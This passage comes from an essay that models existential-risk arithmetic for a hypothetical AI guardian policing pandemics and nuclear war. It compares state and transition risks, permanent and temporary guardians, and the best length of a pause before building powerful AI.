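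Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined the AI version and listed 18 premises it might need. For example, aligned AI must be able to solve the other existential risks and keep them solved. Rethink Priorities gives no probabilities for the premises and doesn't claim that all of them are essential, but it recommends giving the whole story a low probability. If each premise were 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all 18 are true would be about 15%. Carl Shulman, whom the organisation quotes, is much more optimistic and thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a state in which the risk of catastrophe approaches zero.

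A guardian could be valuable even if humanity has only a small chance of securing its long-term survival. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests a chance of 5% or 10%. If there were a 5% chance that risk would fall to 0.01% after this century, and otherwise it never fell, policing the short list for one century would be worth about 15 centuries of civilisation. With a 1% chance, it would be worth about 3. These averages depend almost entirely on an outcome that probably won't happen, so some people reasonably hesitate to base decisions on them.

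The same reply points out that uncertainty about the size of a constant risk also makes a long future more likely. The Stern Review of the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which gives humanity a less than 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this annual figure is at least ten times too high. If Stern's figure and one ten times lower are equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, almost entirely because the lower figure might be right.

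Another reader of Harris's summary expected risk to fall once there were no more important technologies to discover. People could then build defences against every known danger without worrying about surprises. Risk would stay high only if some threat had no affordable defence, and the reader put the chance of that at perhaps 20%.

A limited mandate weakens the argument from AI, because it prevents the guardian from dealing with risks outside the short list. By Ord's figures, policing the list would leave a 14.9% risk in every century if people ignored the guardian's warnings about those other risks. People would have to find another way to end the remaining danger.

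### State risks and transition risks

Whether a risk continues depends partly on whether it is a state risk or a transition risk, a distinction that seems to come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable situation, so it accumulates with time. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth over two centuries than over one. A transition risk comes from a change, such as building the first superintelligence, and people who get through the change safely don't face that risk again.

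McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, sorts Ord's estimates this way. He treats nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters as state risks, and engineered pandemics, misaligned AI and unforeseen technologies as transition risks. Some of these are hard to classify, and competition and lock-in aren't on his list:

| Source of risk | Likely kind | What could change the classification |
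|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | State | Countries could give up the weapons |
| Engineered pandemics | Transition, if defences catch up | A state risk if attackers keep the advantage |
| Misaligned AI | Mostly transition | A state risk if people keep building new rivals |
| Unforeseen technologies | A series of transitions | Ends only when dangerous discoveries run out |
| Lock-in | State | Ends if institutions make permanent tyranny impossible |
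| Competitive value erosion | State, with losses that build up | Ends if people learn to control competition |

Engineered pandemics matter most here because they make up nearly all of the short list's risk in Ord's table. The next table assumes that humanity survives this century and compares how long it would last afterwards, on average, with and without a permanent guardian. It leaves out competition and lock-in, which Ord doesn't estimate separately.

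| Risks that continue at Ord's rates | No guardian | Short list | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, environmental damage and natural risks | 313 centuries | 455 centuries | 31% |
| The same, plus engineered pandemics | 27 centuries | 455 centuries | 94% |
| The same, plus engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies | 15 centuries | 28 centuries | 48% |
| All the risks in Ord's table | 5.6 centuries | 6.7 centuries | 16% |

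A short list that looks inadequate this century could therefore cover most of the risk later, if people get past the dangers of AI and new inventions but never find a good defence against pathogens. If they do find one, the guardian will have much less to do.

### A permanent guardian or a temporary one

A temporary guardian would police its list for a limited time. Goertzel's AI Nanny, for example, would have to stop within 200 years. Suppose that every risk in Ord's table continues and a guardian polices the short list for only the first century. If nothing else changes, average survival rises from 5.6 centuries to 5.8, compared with 6.7 for a permanent guardian. But average survival rises to 10.5 centuries if people use the first century to halve all later risk, and to 49 centuries if they use it to cut later risk by 90%.

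A temporary guardian is worth more than the share of risk it removes suggests if it gives people time to reduce later risk in ways they otherwise couldn't. Humanity ends up safer than under a permanent guardian with no such progress only if people remove a larger share of later risk than the guardian would, that is, more than 16% with the short list or more than 69% with the extended list.

A permanent guardian could gain humanity the same time and then keep working. The main reason to retire it is that the guardian is itself a state risk. If it had a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe each century, humanity would last at most 100 centuries on average, however safe everything else became. Retiring it would make sense once people could keep the listed risks below the guardian's own without it.

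A guardian that polices only pathogens and warheads, however, wouldn't slow down AI companies, competition between states or the discovery of new technologies. People would be more likely to survive to deal with these problems, but would have no extra years before they became urgent. A guardian with the extended list could hold back dangerous AI while researchers learned to build it safely. That might also slow gradual disempowerment and the discovery of other dangerous technologies, since AI could speed up both.

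### How long to wait

McAleese compared the risk that waiting to build a superintelligence would remove with the risk it would add. He guessed that one built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. He put the state risks in Ord's table at only 0.003% a year, so if those were the only other dangers, people could wait 1,000 years with little added risk. But engineered pandemics, unforeseen technologies and other human-made risks add about 8% a century. He guessed that research would make roughly steady progress. If it instead brought diminishing returns, another year of waiting would eventually add more risk than it removed.

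His figures can be adapted to a guardian that polices the extended list during a pause and then lets people build powerful AI. This version assumes that research brings diminishing returns, so the danger from AI starts at 50% and halves every 25 years. That matches McAleese's estimate at 25 years, but progress then slows. The guardian blocks engineered pandemics and nuclear war, but the other risks continue at Ord's rates. The table shows humanity's chance of surviving both the pause and the arrival of powerful AI, for different amounts of added risk from competition and lock-in.

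| Added risk per century | Best length of pause | Chance of survival with the best pause | Chance of survival with a 200-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 116 years | 92% | 89% |
| 15% | 69 years | 80% | 64% |
| 50% | 31 years | 62% | 22% |

Without any pause, the chance of survival is 50%. If competition and lock-in add little risk, the exact length of the pause hardly matters. If they add a 50% risk per century, waiting 200 years is much worse than not waiting, because people solve alignment but probably lose their future in some other way during the wait.

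The last row is probably too pessimistic for a pause that also holds back AI, because the fastest kinds of value erosion depend on AI replacing people. A guardian that stopped only misaligned AI while companies automated everything else would come closer to that row. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom's 2002 warning that values could erode slowly even after near-term choices had made their loss inevitable. People might therefore use up the time a guardian gave them without realising they had already made the mistake.

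A long pause also makes the end of the guardian's term more dangerous. McAleese warns that computer chips would keep getting cheaper, so many more groups, some without a safety team, could afford to build a superintelligence once nothing stopped them. Governments would need a way to supervise all of these groups before the guardian's term ended, or much of the danger the guardian had held back could return at once.
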